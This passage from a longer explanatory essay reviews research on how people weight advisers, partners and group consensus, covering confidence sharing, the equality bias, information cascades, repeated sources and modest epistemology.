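Nobody has this kind of direct access to another person's senses. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) examined what pairs of people can achieve by talking. Both members of a pair saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Both then learned the right answer.

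The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their answers changed as the difference in contrast changed. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the SD of a person's perception, so s² is proportional to precision. If two people could tell each other exactly what they perceived and how large their SDs were, they could use inverse-variance weighting. Their precisions would then add up:

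best possible pair sensitivity = √(s₁² + s₂²)

Bahrami and colleagues propose that people share only their confidence, which the model represents as the perceived difference divided by the person's SD. Suppose one person has an SD of 1 and perceives a difference of 2 in favour of the first display, while the other has an SD of 3 and perceives a difference of 6 in favour of the second. Both perceptions are two SDs from zero, so each person is about 98% sure and the pair is deadlocked. Inverse-variance weighting would favour the more precise person's choice, because it divides each difference by the variance, and 2 ÷ 1 is more than 6 ÷ 9. If the difference were as large as the less precise person thinks, the more precise one would almost certainly have perceived a difference in the same direction.

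Adding log odds wouldn't break the deadlock either. Both perceptions depend on the size of the contrast difference, so they are not conditionally independent given which display contained the target.

In the model, the pair adds the two confidence figures and chooses whichever display the total favours. If the true difference is D, the total is on average D/σ₁ + D/σ₂. Dividing a perception by its own SD gives it a variance of 1, so the total of two independent figures has a variance of 2 and an SD of √2. The pair's sensitivity is the average total per unit of D, divided by that SD. Since s is proportional to 1/σ:

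pair sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

This amounts to weighting each perception by the inverse of its SD instead of its variance. The driver would make the same mistake if she gave her own estimate a weight of one-third, which raised her variance from 80 to 89. The loss is small when two people are similar, but the pair does worse than its better member if:

(s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2 < s₁, which means s₂ < (√2 − 1) × s₁, or about 0.41 × s₁

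| Weaker person's sensitivity, as a share of the stronger's | Pair sharing confidence, relative to the stronger person | Best possible pair, relative to the stronger person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Sharing confidence starts to do harm when the weaker person's variance is 5.8 times the stronger's. Equal averaging starts to do harm at a ratio of three, so sharing confidence is safer. But it can still fail badly if the weaker person perceives only noise. Their confidence figure is then just as variable as the stronger person's, and the pair's sensitivity falls to 71% of the stronger person's alone.

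### Whether pairs behave this way

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar ability did significantly better together than their better member did alone. This fits both formulas, which give nearly the same answer for similar people. In the second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one person's display, to both or to neither, at random on each trial. The 11 pairs gained from working together when their displays were equally clear, but not reliably when one was noisier. When the weaker person's sensitivity was below 0.4 of the stronger's, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

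The confidence-sharing formula predicts that a pair's relative sensitivity, plotted against the ratio of its members' sensitivities, will follow a line with a slope and an intercept of 0.71. The fitted line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74, which puts the threshold at a ratio of 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. This is a good fit, though the 44 points came from only 11 pairs. Pairs with unequal displays also fell significantly short of the best possible sensitivity. But Bahrami and colleagues can't rule out that people shared both their perceptions and their SDs and combined them badly.

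Two more experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who talked but never learned the right answers still outperformed theirs. Talking therefore gave people information about particular trials that they could not get from a record of past answers.

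Later studies found similar benefits. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, pairs in two age groups were on average 1.13 and 1.25 times as sensitive as their better member. Given how similar the partners were, the confidence-sharing formula would give 1.20 and 1.24. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the benefit without letting the partners interact, which suggests that confidence can account for much of it. But *Does interaction matter?* finds that a simple rule based on confidence is as accurate as discussion only when two people are about equally reliable. Otherwise discussion is more accurate, because people also judge how believable each other's confidence is.

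However, people don't judge others' reliability well enough. In the 2010 experiment with added noise, nobody could have learned who the weaker partner was, because that changed from trial to trial. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, gave the noisy display to the same person throughout. After every trial, both partners saw who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member.

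Another 15 pairs didn't talk, but each person marked their choice and confidence on a five-step scale for the other to see. They did no worse than their better member, and significantly better than the pairs who talked. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people in conversation assume their partner's information is as reliable as their own. When both partners had equally clear displays, though, pairs who only talked did best, and having to use the scale as well reduced their gain.

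### Giving unequal partners an equal say

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, directly studied how people weight the opinions of partners of different ability. They paired 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China for 256 trials of a similar task. Each man stated his choice and his confidence. If the two disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for both.

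Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), a university press release about the study, reports that the more competent partner was right in about 70% of disagreements but sided with the other man more than 40% of the time. The less competent partner was right in about 30%, but sided with the better man only about half the time. The researchers call this tendency to treat partners as similarly competent the equality bias.

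According to the press release, the more competent partner should have given way 30% of the time. That would be right if he could tell which 30% of disagreements he had got wrong. If he couldn't, he should never have given way, because doing so at random 30% of the time would have lowered his accuracy on disagreements from 70% to 58%. The ideal figure depends on how well the two men's confidence indicated who was right, but by either standard the less competent partner had too much influence.

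The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men a running record of how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct answers. They found no significant differences between the three countries. The press release calls the bias a "universal human trait", but a sample of 98 men is weak evidence for that claim.

Egocentric discounting may explain why a weak partner trusts himself too much, but not why a strong partner gives way too often. Both adjust too little for the difference in ability. In the moving-dots experiments from 2026, people also responded to an adviser's accuracy only about a third as strongly as they should have, although they started from a bias towards their own judgement. The difference in starting point may arise because Mahmoodi's participants were deciding on behalf of a real partner, while the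 advisers in the dot experiments were artificial and nobody else had a stake in the answer.

Several social motives could lead people to give each other an equal say. The researchers suggest that people may not want sole responsibility for a joint decision, that weaker partners want to feel included, and that stronger ones don't want to exclude them. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, adds the wish to avoid conflict. It also reports that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability even from a listener who wants to weight them correctly.

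*Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* tested the same pairs under two conditions. Pairs gave the less reliable partner too much credit when they made private decisions before a joint one, but the more reliable partner rightly dominated when they negotiated a joint decision from the start. Committing to an answer first may therefore strengthen the equality bias, just as it seems to strengthen people's preference for their own estimates.

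### Listening to people who listen

People also change the weight they give others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, asked students in Germany to mark where a dot had appeared on a screen. Each student then saw a partner's estimate, and the two took turns revising their answers. The partner was really an algorithm whose first estimates were equally accurate in every condition, but it could be programmed to take the student's estimates into account or mostly ignore them.

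In the first experiment, students gave more weight to a partner who heeded them than to one who didn't. In the second, 30 students worked with a single partner, an algorithm presented as a person. In one part of the experiment, the partner moved halfway towards the student's estimates on average, and in another only 7% of the way. Students gave the partner about 0.06 more weight while it was heeding them. Another 30 students worked with the same algorithm but believed it was a computer, and they showed no such effect.

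The students rated the partner's performance about the same in both parts, so they weren't simply inferring that a partner who agreed with them was more accurate. They rated their own performance lower when the partner ignored them, which would have been a reason to give the partner more weight, but they gave a supposedly human partner less. Mahmoodi and colleagues suggest that people follow a norm of returning influence, either to keep their influence over someone who listens or to punish someone who doesn't. People wouldn't expect a computer to follow that norm.

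The effect of reciprocity is small compared with the general tendency to underweight advice. Students gave the supposed human a mean weight of 0.34 and the computer 0.42. If student and partner are equally accurate and independent, raising the partner's weight from 0.31 to 0.37 reduces the SD of the final estimate by only about 3%. Reciprocity could reduce accuracy more in a group where the most accurate member rarely changes their mind, because others would give that person's opinion less weight in return.

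### Judging an adviser without feedback

Most people never find out whether the advice they received was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people judge advisers when this happens. One clue is how often an adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability a on questions with two possible answers, and an independent adviser is right with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

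chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is 80% accurate 62% of the time, and with one who is 60% accurate 54% of the time. The agreement rates are therefore in the right order, but they differ by only 8 points, while the advisers' accuracy differs by 20. With feedback on the correct answers, it would take about 40 questions per adviser for the difference between them to be twice its standard error, compared with about 300 using agreement alone. Someone who treats the rate of agreement as the adviser's accuracy will never conclude that an adviser is better than they are, because even a perfect adviser agrees with them only 70% of the time.

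People can learn more about an adviser by considering their own confidence. If the driver is nearly certain of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but if she is guessing, she learns little from the disagreement. In Pescetelli and Yeung's simple model, a person who is 80% sure treats a disagreeing adviser as having a 20% chance of being right. Confident judgements therefore serve as a rough substitute for feedback. An adviser who agrees on those questions and disagrees mainly on the guesses may well be more accurate than the person judging them.

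To test this, Pescetelli and Yeung showed people two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants answered and rated their confidence, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, then answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether she was right.

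Half of the 46 participants never learned whether individual answers were right, but advisers who were more accurate, or whose confidence was informative, still influenced them more. These participants also tended to rate such advisers as more trustworthy, though the differences fell just short of significance. The groups with and without feedback did not differ reliably, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

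### Mistaking shared errors for reliability

Agreement is a good guide to reliability only if errors are independent. Suppose the driver knows her SD is 20 kilometres and tries to work out a friend's from how far apart their estimates usually are. If their errors are independent and the gap has a variance of 800, she can subtract her own variance of 400 and correctly conclude that the friend's is also 400.

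But if they learned the roads from the same map and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is only 400. Subtracting her own 400 leaves zero, so she would conclude that her friend is never wrong. She would then adopt the friend's estimate outright and believe it exact, although its SD is still 20. Weighting the two estimates equally would have given an SD of 17.3. Shared errors reduce the effective number of opinions and also make the people who share them look more reliable.

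Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Each adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time, and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. The two informative cases were these:

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Chance the participant is right after agreement | After disagreement |
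|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often disagrees | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |

Participants start with a 70% chance of being right, so agreement from the inaccurate adviser should make them slightly less confident. Disagreement from the accurate adviser should usually make them change their answer.

Without feedback, participants trusted the advisers who often agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy had no apparent effect on their trust ratings. Accuracy did have a borderline effect on how far advice moved participants' confidence, so they may have been more sensitive to it than their ratings showed. With feedback, accuracy mattered more than agreement, but participants still favoured advisers who agreed with them over equally accurate ones who didn't.

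A third experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. When participants were right, one adviser agreed more often if they were confident, another agreed more often if they were unsure, and the third adviser's agreement did not depend on their confidence. Without feedback, the 23 participants trusted the adviser who tended to agree when they were confident significantly more than the one whose agreement did not depend on confidence. They also trusted her more than the one who tended to agree when they were unsure, but that difference was not significant.

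With feedback, the ranking changed, and participants trusted the adviser who agreed with them when they were unsure more than the one who agreed when they were confident. This was reasonable, because confirmation is more useful to someone who is unsure. The simple model based on confidence didn't predict all of these rankings, but it predicted that people without feedback would trust an adviser who agreed with them when they were confident.

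## Do people follow a group when the evidence favours it?

People usually move less than halfway towards the opinion of one adviser whose judgment is as good as their own. Several people who agree are stronger evidence than any one of them, so ignoring them should reduce accuracy more. Economists study whether people follow a group using a game in which players guess one after another and can see the earlier guesses.

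### Guessing against one's own signal

One of two states, A or B, is true, and nobody knows which. Each player receives a private signal favouring one state, sees what earlier players guessed but not their signals, and guesses once. A right guess wins a prize. Suppose that A and B are equally likely at the start and that each signal is right two times in three, independently of the others. A signal for A then doubles the odds of A, and a signal for B halves them.

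| Player | Own signal | Earlier guesses | Odds of A | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 2:1 | A |
| 2 | A | A | 4:1 | A |
| 3 | B | A, A | 2:1 | A |
| 4 | B | A, A, A | 2:1 | A |

Player 2 guesses A. If her signal had favoured B, her odds would have been even. If players follow their own signal in a tie, player 3 can therefore work out the first two signals from the guesses. Those two signals make the odds of A 4:1, and his own signal for B lowers them to 2:1, so he should still guess A.

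Player 3 would have guessed A with either signal, so player 4 learns nothing from his guess. She should also guess A whatever her signal is, and so should everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred guesses of A in a row would reflect only the first two signals, and would be right 80% of the time.

Real players don't all reason this way, and that changes the best guess. If the first three players had simply followed their own signals, their three guesses of A would reveal three A signals, and player 4's odds would be 4:1 instead of 2:1. To find out whether she should follow the others, researchers need to know how earlier players actually chose their guesses.

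Weizsäcker (2008), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments with this kind of game. He used the results to estimate how often a player's own signal was wrong in each situation. He then tested whether players had rational expectations, which here means that they correctly judge what others' guesses are worth. Such players would contradict their own signal whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right (odds above 1:1). The average player did so only when the odds exceeded about 2:1.

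Player 3 is exactly at that threshold, so someone who behaved like the average player would be about equally likely to guess A or B. His own signal favours B by 2:1, so the other guesses must favour A by 4:1 for him to reach the threshold. He is treating his one signal as if it were as strong as two other people's signals. When following others was best, players earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

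### A correction that leaves a smaller bias

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a problem with these estimates. The experimenters had told the players the chance of each state and the accuracy of the signals, but Weizsäcker's method in effect estimated both from the results of each experiment, where luck could make a signal look more or less accurate than it was. In four experimental treatments, his method implied that a first player, who has only her own signal, would do better to guess against it.

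The researchers tested Weizsäcker's method on simulated players who knew the true probabilities and made occasional mistakes, but fewer when mistakes were costly. In one simulation, these players made the right choice 88% of the time when following others was best. The method estimated this rate at 61%, so it could make sensible players look much less willing to follow others than they were.

They then used the true probabilities to re-estimate the value of following others. Their data cover 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people and overlap with Weizsäcker's by about 95%.

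| | Weizsäcker's estimate | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which half of players contradict it | 68% | 61% |
| The same threshold as odds | 2.1:1 | 1.6:1 |
| Right choices when following others is best | 44% | 60% |

The re-analysis still rejects rational expectations. Players chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal, but only 60% of the time when they should have followed others. Their earnings differed less, at 93% of what the best choices would have earned in the first case and 87% in the second. Many of their mistakes probably came when the odds were close to even and a wrong choice cost little.

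The rise from 53% to 87% overstates the correction, because the two percentages don't seem to measure the same thing. Random guessing wins half of the prizes, so the 53%, which is slightly better than random, is presumably a share of all the prizes. The 87% is a share of what the best guesses would win. If the best guess is right two times in three, it wins about 67% of the prizes, and 87% of that is 58%.

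Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also mention that the bias towards one's own signal nearly disappeared in a later experiment they ran, which had almost 20,000 decisions in a single version of the game. The bias in the pooled data is real, but it is smaller than Weizsäcker estimated and may depend on the version of the game.

### Human and AI colleagues

The diagnosis task that Zhong and colleagues published in March 2026 is a version of the same game. The patient's symptom is the private signal, and the earlier guesses are diagnoses by human or AI clinicians. In the first study, the symptom and every diagnosis each had a two-in-three chance of being right, and participants knew that each clinician had independent information. Sixty people diagnosed 52 imaginary patients and stated their confidence in each diagnosis.

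The researchers used those confidence ratings to estimate a weight for each kind of source. The weight multiplies the log odds implied by the source's evidence, so someone following Bayes' rule would give every source a weight of 1. In a second study, another 50 people saw sources whose stated accuracy ranged from about 55% to 99%.

| Source | Weight when all sources were equally accurate | Weight when accuracy varied |
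|---|---|---|
| Patient's symptom | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Human clinician | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| AI clinician | 0.87 | 0.30 |

Suppose the symptom points to one disease and two clinicians diagnose the other. This is player 3's position, and the clinicians have a 67% probability of being right. The first study's weights imply that the average participant would side with them narrowly, with 60% confidence if they are human and 56% if they are AI. Many participants would not, because the weight people gave the symptom varied widely, with an SD of about 1.4.

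People gave human clinicians the correct weight on average, so their mistake was mainly to overrate the symptom. They also treated human and AI clinicians differently, although they had no statistical reason to. When the clinicians supported the symptom, participants followed it 84% of the time if the clinicians were human and 78% if they were AI. Zhong and colleagues count this difference as normative influence, but the clinicians were imaginary, so participants could not gain their approval. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have thought the human clinicians more reliable.

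In the second study, the difference between human and AI advice disappeared, and people gave both far too little weight. With a weight of 0.30, advice that should raise confidence from 50% to 90% would raise it only to 66%. Participants chose the more probable diagnosis 68% of the time when its probability was 99%, no more often than when its probability was 56%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that combining several different accuracies was too demanding.

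Even so, the participants considered how accurate the advisers were, not just how many were on each side. Each patient had three advisers of one kind and one of the other. People followed the three about 75% of the time when the three were more accurate than the fourth, but only about 32% of the time when they were less accurate. Their confidence, however, was far from what the stated percentages justified.

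### One person who agrees can outweigh two who don't

In these games a group can only say A or B, but when people estimate a quantity, they can also see how far each opinion is from their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, asked people to make an estimate and then showed them two, four or eight opinions. People heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own. Their accuracy still improved considerably, but less than it could have, because they chose which opinions to discount by comparing them with their own estimate.

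Distance can be a good reason to doubt an opinion when errors have heavy tails, but people should also apply that reasoning to their own estimate. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (Molleman, Tump and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to check whether they do. Ninety-five Americans looked at a picture of a group of animals for six seconds and estimated how many there were. They then saw the estimates of three earlier participants and could revise their own. The researchers varied how the three estimates were spread out but kept their average at the same relative distance from the participant's first answer.

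The table shows the effect using the driver's estimate of 100 kilometres and three friends' estimates, which average 130. The friends' figures are examples of each pattern, but the shares are the ones Molleman and colleagues measured.

| Friends' estimates | Average share of the distance moved | Where that would put the driver | Median of all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125, 130, 135 | 42% | 112.6 | 127.5 |
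| 105, 130, 155 | 29% | 108.7 | 117.5 |
| 116, 116, 158 | 37% | 111.1 | 116 |
| 102, 144, 144 | 28% | 108.4 | 123 |

If everyone is equally accurate and independent, the driver should move 75% of the way to the others' average in every row, to 122.5. People moved much less, and they moved least when one person nearly agreed with them. In that case they often kept their first answer or adopted the closest person's answer. In the last row, the driver takes little notice of the two who say 144 because one friend says 102.

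The median, here the midpoint of the two middle estimates, is a simple way to limit the influence of outliers without favouring anybody. It gives some support for caution in the third row, where one friend's estimate is far from all the others. In the first row, though, the driver's own estimate is the outlier, so a rule that discounts outliers should move her further than 75%. In the last row, two estimates are near 100 and two are at 144, so distance gives her no reason to prefer the pair that includes her own.

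Disagreement among the friends suggests that people find this distance hard to estimate, which should make her less sure of the answer but isn't a good reason to favour herself either. If she is no better at estimating than they are, she has as much reason to doubt her own figure as theirs.

The participants could average estimates. In a control condition, they didn't see the animals and answered using four other people's estimates, spread out in the same ways. Their answers were close to the plain average, although they gave slightly more weight to estimates that were close together. The large discounts appeared only when one of the four estimates was their own.

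### Inferring skill from agreement

Agreement also affects how competent people think a group is. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue that it should, because the spread of independent, unbiased estimates reflects the size of their errors. An observer who knows nothing about the task can still infer that three strangers who answer 1,490, 1,500 and 1,510 are probably better at it than three who answer 1,300, 1,500 and 1,700. In the paper's simulations, close agreement was always a better sign of accurate answers than of skilled people, because unskilled people sometimes agree by luck.

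The researchers tested this in six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain. In the first, 200 participants saw the answers of three or ten players in games the participants knew nothing about. The researchers generated the answers with a standard deviation of either 20 or 150. When the answers were close together, participants rated their confidence in the correct answer at 4.56 on a seven-point scale and the players' skill at 4.75. When the answers were spread out, the ratings were 3.19 and 3.52.

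These judgements are reasonable because the participants had learned that the players answered independently. The second experiment compared independent players with players who had talked at length before answering. All the answers were close together. Participants were slightly more confident in the answers of the players who had talked (4.03 against 3.78), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

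That might be a mistake, since one persuasive player could have convinced the others of a wrong answer, so agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence of skill. But Pfänder and colleagues point out that groups often answer better after a discussion, including on numerical questions. Nobody can say what the correct ratings were without knowing which effect is larger.

The third experiment gave participants a much better reason to ignore agreement. Three experts predicted the price of a stock, and some participants read that all three owned the stock and would profit if others believed in a particular price. The experts' predictions clustered around that price. Agreement raised the experts' accuracy rating by 1.88 points when they had no such interest, and still raised it by 0.89 points when they did.

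Participants therefore noticed the shared motive but corrected for only about half of its effect. Agreement on a figure that everyone is paid to promote should count as very weak evidence of its accuracy. The overall pattern was the same in the other three experiments, which used choices between options instead of numbers. People trusted those who agreed, but less so when they knew of a common bias.

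### Four posts from one person

On social media, the number of messages supporting a claim can be much larger than the number of people posting them. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, separated the two. They showed 344 people mock Twitter threads on 20 topics, such as whether narcissists are more political. Participants rated how far they agreed with a claim, read replies to it and rated it again. Four replies took the same side. These came from either one person or four, and either repeated one argument or gave four different ones. The thread also contained zero, one or four replies taking the opposite side.

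The balance of posts affected people's beliefs about twice as much as the number of people who wrote them. Variety of argument made almost no difference, and four versions of one argument were, if anything, slightly more persuasive than four separate arguments. Beliefs hardly moved when there were four posts on each side. The opposing posts always came from four people with four different arguments, yet one person making the same point four times was roughly enough to balance them.

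Participants probably read the text, because that was the only way to tell which side a post was on. Ransom and colleagues offer a better defence of ignoring variety. The researchers may have had to include weak arguments to reach four, and a weak argument can make readers suspect that no strong one exists. Giving one person's repetitions so much weight is harder to defend. Someone who posts four times may care more about the subject than someone who posts once, but posting more often does not give them four people's evidence.

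### Many voices and one source

Different people can also repeat evidence from a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked people to read news articles in favour of a claim, for example that a new tax policy would help the economy. The articles either cited a different expert each or all cited the same one. Over four experiments, readers were equally confident in the claim either way, even right after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

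Readers did discount repeated reports when the source was an eyewitness to an event. This suggests they understand that repetition adds little evidence, but may not apply this principle to experts. One explanation, proposed by later researchers, is that economists who seem independent often use the same data, so four of them may provide little more evidence than one. If so, readers noticed when reports repeated a single expert, but doubted that separate experts were independent.

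Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, tried to rule this out by making each source's evidence clearly separate. Participants judged 60 claims, each after reading posts by four people. Each person shared a report of a university's or news organisation's own investigation and explained how it had persuaded them. The four people shared either four different reports or the same one. Almost all participants moved towards the group's view when it was unanimous, but only about a third responded differently depending on whether the group shared one report or four. A quarter of that third found one shared report more convincing than four separate ones.

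The fuller version of the study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), reports a similar result with 78 participants. Participants also moved further towards a consensus on claims that probably had a true answer, such as whether scientists had discovered a new species of jellyfish, than on matters of taste.

Someone might prefer the single report because four people examined it and all found it credible. Their approval can justify some extra trust, but rarely as much as four separate reports would. Suppose each report is right 70% of the time, and a reader starts at even odds. If four independent reports agree, the probability that they are right is 97%. One shared report would deserve the same confidence only if the approval of the four people who shared it raised its reliability from 70% to 97%. Ordinary readers usually can't check a news story that well.

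Most of these studies used only three or four messages. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, used ten. Participants first saw one expert in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. They then saw three sets of three posts from different news outlets, all in favour. For some participants, each post cited a new expert, while for others every post cited the same expert as before.

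The first set raised confidence about equally in both groups. After that, posts about new experts kept raising it, but more posts about the same expert had no effect. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with posts against the crops. People can therefore tell repetition from independent support, but they seem to need several repetitions before they act on the difference. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, because the analysis left out participants who misremembered whether they had seen one expert or many.

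### When people use a group too little or too much

A fear that the group's members share their errors can't explain the low weights in the animal-counting experiment. In the condition with the closest agreement, people moved 42% of the way towards the estimates of three others. That weight would be right for a group worth 0.72 independent people, if everyone is equally accurate and the participant's own error is independent of the group's. But even three people who had copied one another would be worth one independent person, which would justify moving 50% of the way.

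Suspecting the advisers of careless guessing is also a poor reason to discount the group here. It can justify giving a single unknown adviser less than half the weight, but three careless people would seldom give nearly the same number. People clearly gave the group too little weight in this case, especially when one member agreed with them.

The studies of repeated sources measure how much an extra message changes a belief, but not how strong the belief should have been before it. A person can therefore give a group too little weight overall and still give its fourth copied opinion as much weight as a fourth independent one. That person would be too slow to follow well-informed groups and too easily persuaded by repetition.

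In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (May 2026), Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues created a situation in which people could also follow a group too much. They put 600 people in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. In every round, everyone saw a thermometer that showed the true temperature, although they had heard it might be unreliable. Each group's temperature stayed the same throughout, but could be anything from 50 to 250, with no units named. From the second round on, people also saw the others' previous estimates.

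Some groups saw these estimates as their members had entered them. In others, the computer added a random error of up to 5 units. Sometimes each reader received a separate error, as when one person mishears a message. At other times all three readers saw the same wrong number, as when someone posts a misprinted figure.

Separate errors largely cancel out across a group. Each of the four estimates has three readers, so there are twelve separate errors per round. With shared errors there are only four, so the variance of the average error is three times as large. Any two readers also have two of their three sources in common, so in theory the errors added to what they see have a correlation of about 0.67. The measured correlation was 0.64.

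People gave the others' estimates almost exactly the same weight in both conditions, moving about halfway towards them each round. But groups with shared errors spent 21.7% of rounds clustered around a value at least 5 units from the truth, compared with 10.0% for groups with separate errors. Both kinds of group were about equally likely to reach a wrong consensus at some point, but those with shared errors stayed there longer.

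Groups that saw accurate copies of one another's estimates spent 16.2% of rounds in the same state, which was not significantly different from the figure for shared errors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared errors are worse than separate ones more strongly than the claim that adding errors makes groups worse. GPT agents given the same task became less confident when messages were noisy, but shared errors affected them less than they affected people.

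Moving halfway towards three other people's estimates would be too little if they had independent evidence of equal quality. Here it was too much, because all four people were looking at the same accurate thermometer. Their first estimates averaged 14 to 18 units too low, perhaps because the higher readings seemed implausible for a room. They could have corrected this shared bias by relying on the thermometer rather than on each other's estimates, but they gave the thermometer little further weight once they could compare their estimates with the group's.

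Outside experiments, people often find it hard to tell which of these situations they are in. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, note that people now see many opinions as star ratings, poll results and counts of likes. Very different sets of opinions can produce the same average, and such summaries usually omit people's reasons. Someone who sees only that a film has 4.2 stars can't tell whether its reviewers agreed, whether they had read one another's reviews first, or whether some had reviewed it more than once.

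## When should someone trust the consensus over their own judgement?

The driver moved to 124 kilometres because she knew her friends judged distances as well as she did and had made their estimates separately. Someone who disagrees with most economists, or with every doctor they have asked, rarely knows either of these things. Contributors to the forum LessWrong use the name "modest epistemology" for the view that people in such cases should move towards the average opinion, even if they have strong arguments for their own. The arguments for and against this view are mostly about probabilities and policies, but they all depend on claims about variance, error correlation or bias.

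### One vote each

Lewis defends a strong form of modesty, in which a person's own conviction counts for no more than that of one peer. This extends the equal weight view from a single peer to everyone. His argument returns to Adam and Beatrice, with their credences of 0.8 and 0.4, and adds an outsider called Oliver. The statement is that a certain tree is an oak, and Oliver knows that the two are equally good at identifying trees. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he settles on 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, he would do worse if he leaned towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally good, so Lewis argues that they should do what Oliver does. (He accepts that plain averaging isn't exactly right for probabilities.)

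Giving equally accurate people equal weight is best only if each pair's errors are correlated to the same degree. The driver kept more than an equal share of the weight when her friends had learned the road from one map and she had not. Lewis allows for shared errors. Most people believe in God, but he gives God's existence a credence of about 0.1, partly because those people didn't form their belief independently.

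He recommends deferring even more to people who know more, and compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. If the sundial has a standard deviation of ten minutes and the clock has one of one second, inverse-variance weighting gives the sundial less than three millionths of the weight.

People who reject an expert consensus often point to a flaw in the experts, such as political bias among economists. Lewis asks how the critic is any better. If amateurs have the same bias, everyone should be less certain, but the relative weight given to experts and amateurs should stay the same. Even if the critic is free of the bias, the experts may still be more accurate because they know so much more.

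A person can test whether their own variance is unusually small by writing down estimates before hearing anyone else's and comparing their squared errors with those of the consensus. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. His impression is that their bold claims turn out to be right more often than chance, but less than half the time. He gives no count, so this is weak evidence. If he is right, their disagreement should lower other people's confidence in the consensus, but even they should usually bet on the consensus.

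### Borrowing other people's standards

The philosopher Nick Beckstead proposes that a person believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had that person's evidence. Unlike Lewis's rule, this one gives more weight to the coalition's standards of reasoning than to its current opinions. Someone with evidence the coalition lacks may disagree with it if its members would find that evidence convincing.

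Beckstead advises choosing the coalition of people to trust by signs of good judgement that many people would accept, such as success in a competitive field. The people who most impress us personally tend to share our strengths and blind spots, so their errors correlate with one another's and with ours.

He suggests testing whether an unusual view meets the coalition's standards by trying to convince its members. If many well-informed people change their minds after seeing the evidence, that is a much better sign than winning an argument. A brilliant creationist could beat an ordinary school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change their mind, because the debate mostly measures debating skill.

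A person has to guess what the coalition would think until someone shows it the evidence. That guess carries the person's own errors, so it can't count as an independent opinion. Beckstead thinks his proposal is weakest when a bold idea could bring large benefits, would do little harm if it failed, and will soon prove right or wrong.

### Institutions with little reason to be accurate

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book against modest epistemology, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that the reliability of a consensus depends on incentives. He defers completely to the market on how the prices of heavily traded shares will move relative to one another over the next few months. Anyone who finds an error in those prices can make a fortune by trading on it, and those trades correct the error.

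Yudkowsky did not defer to the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from economists' blogs that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who knew better couldn't profit either, because share prices already reflected the policy. He therefore thought nobody should be surprised if the bank was wrong.

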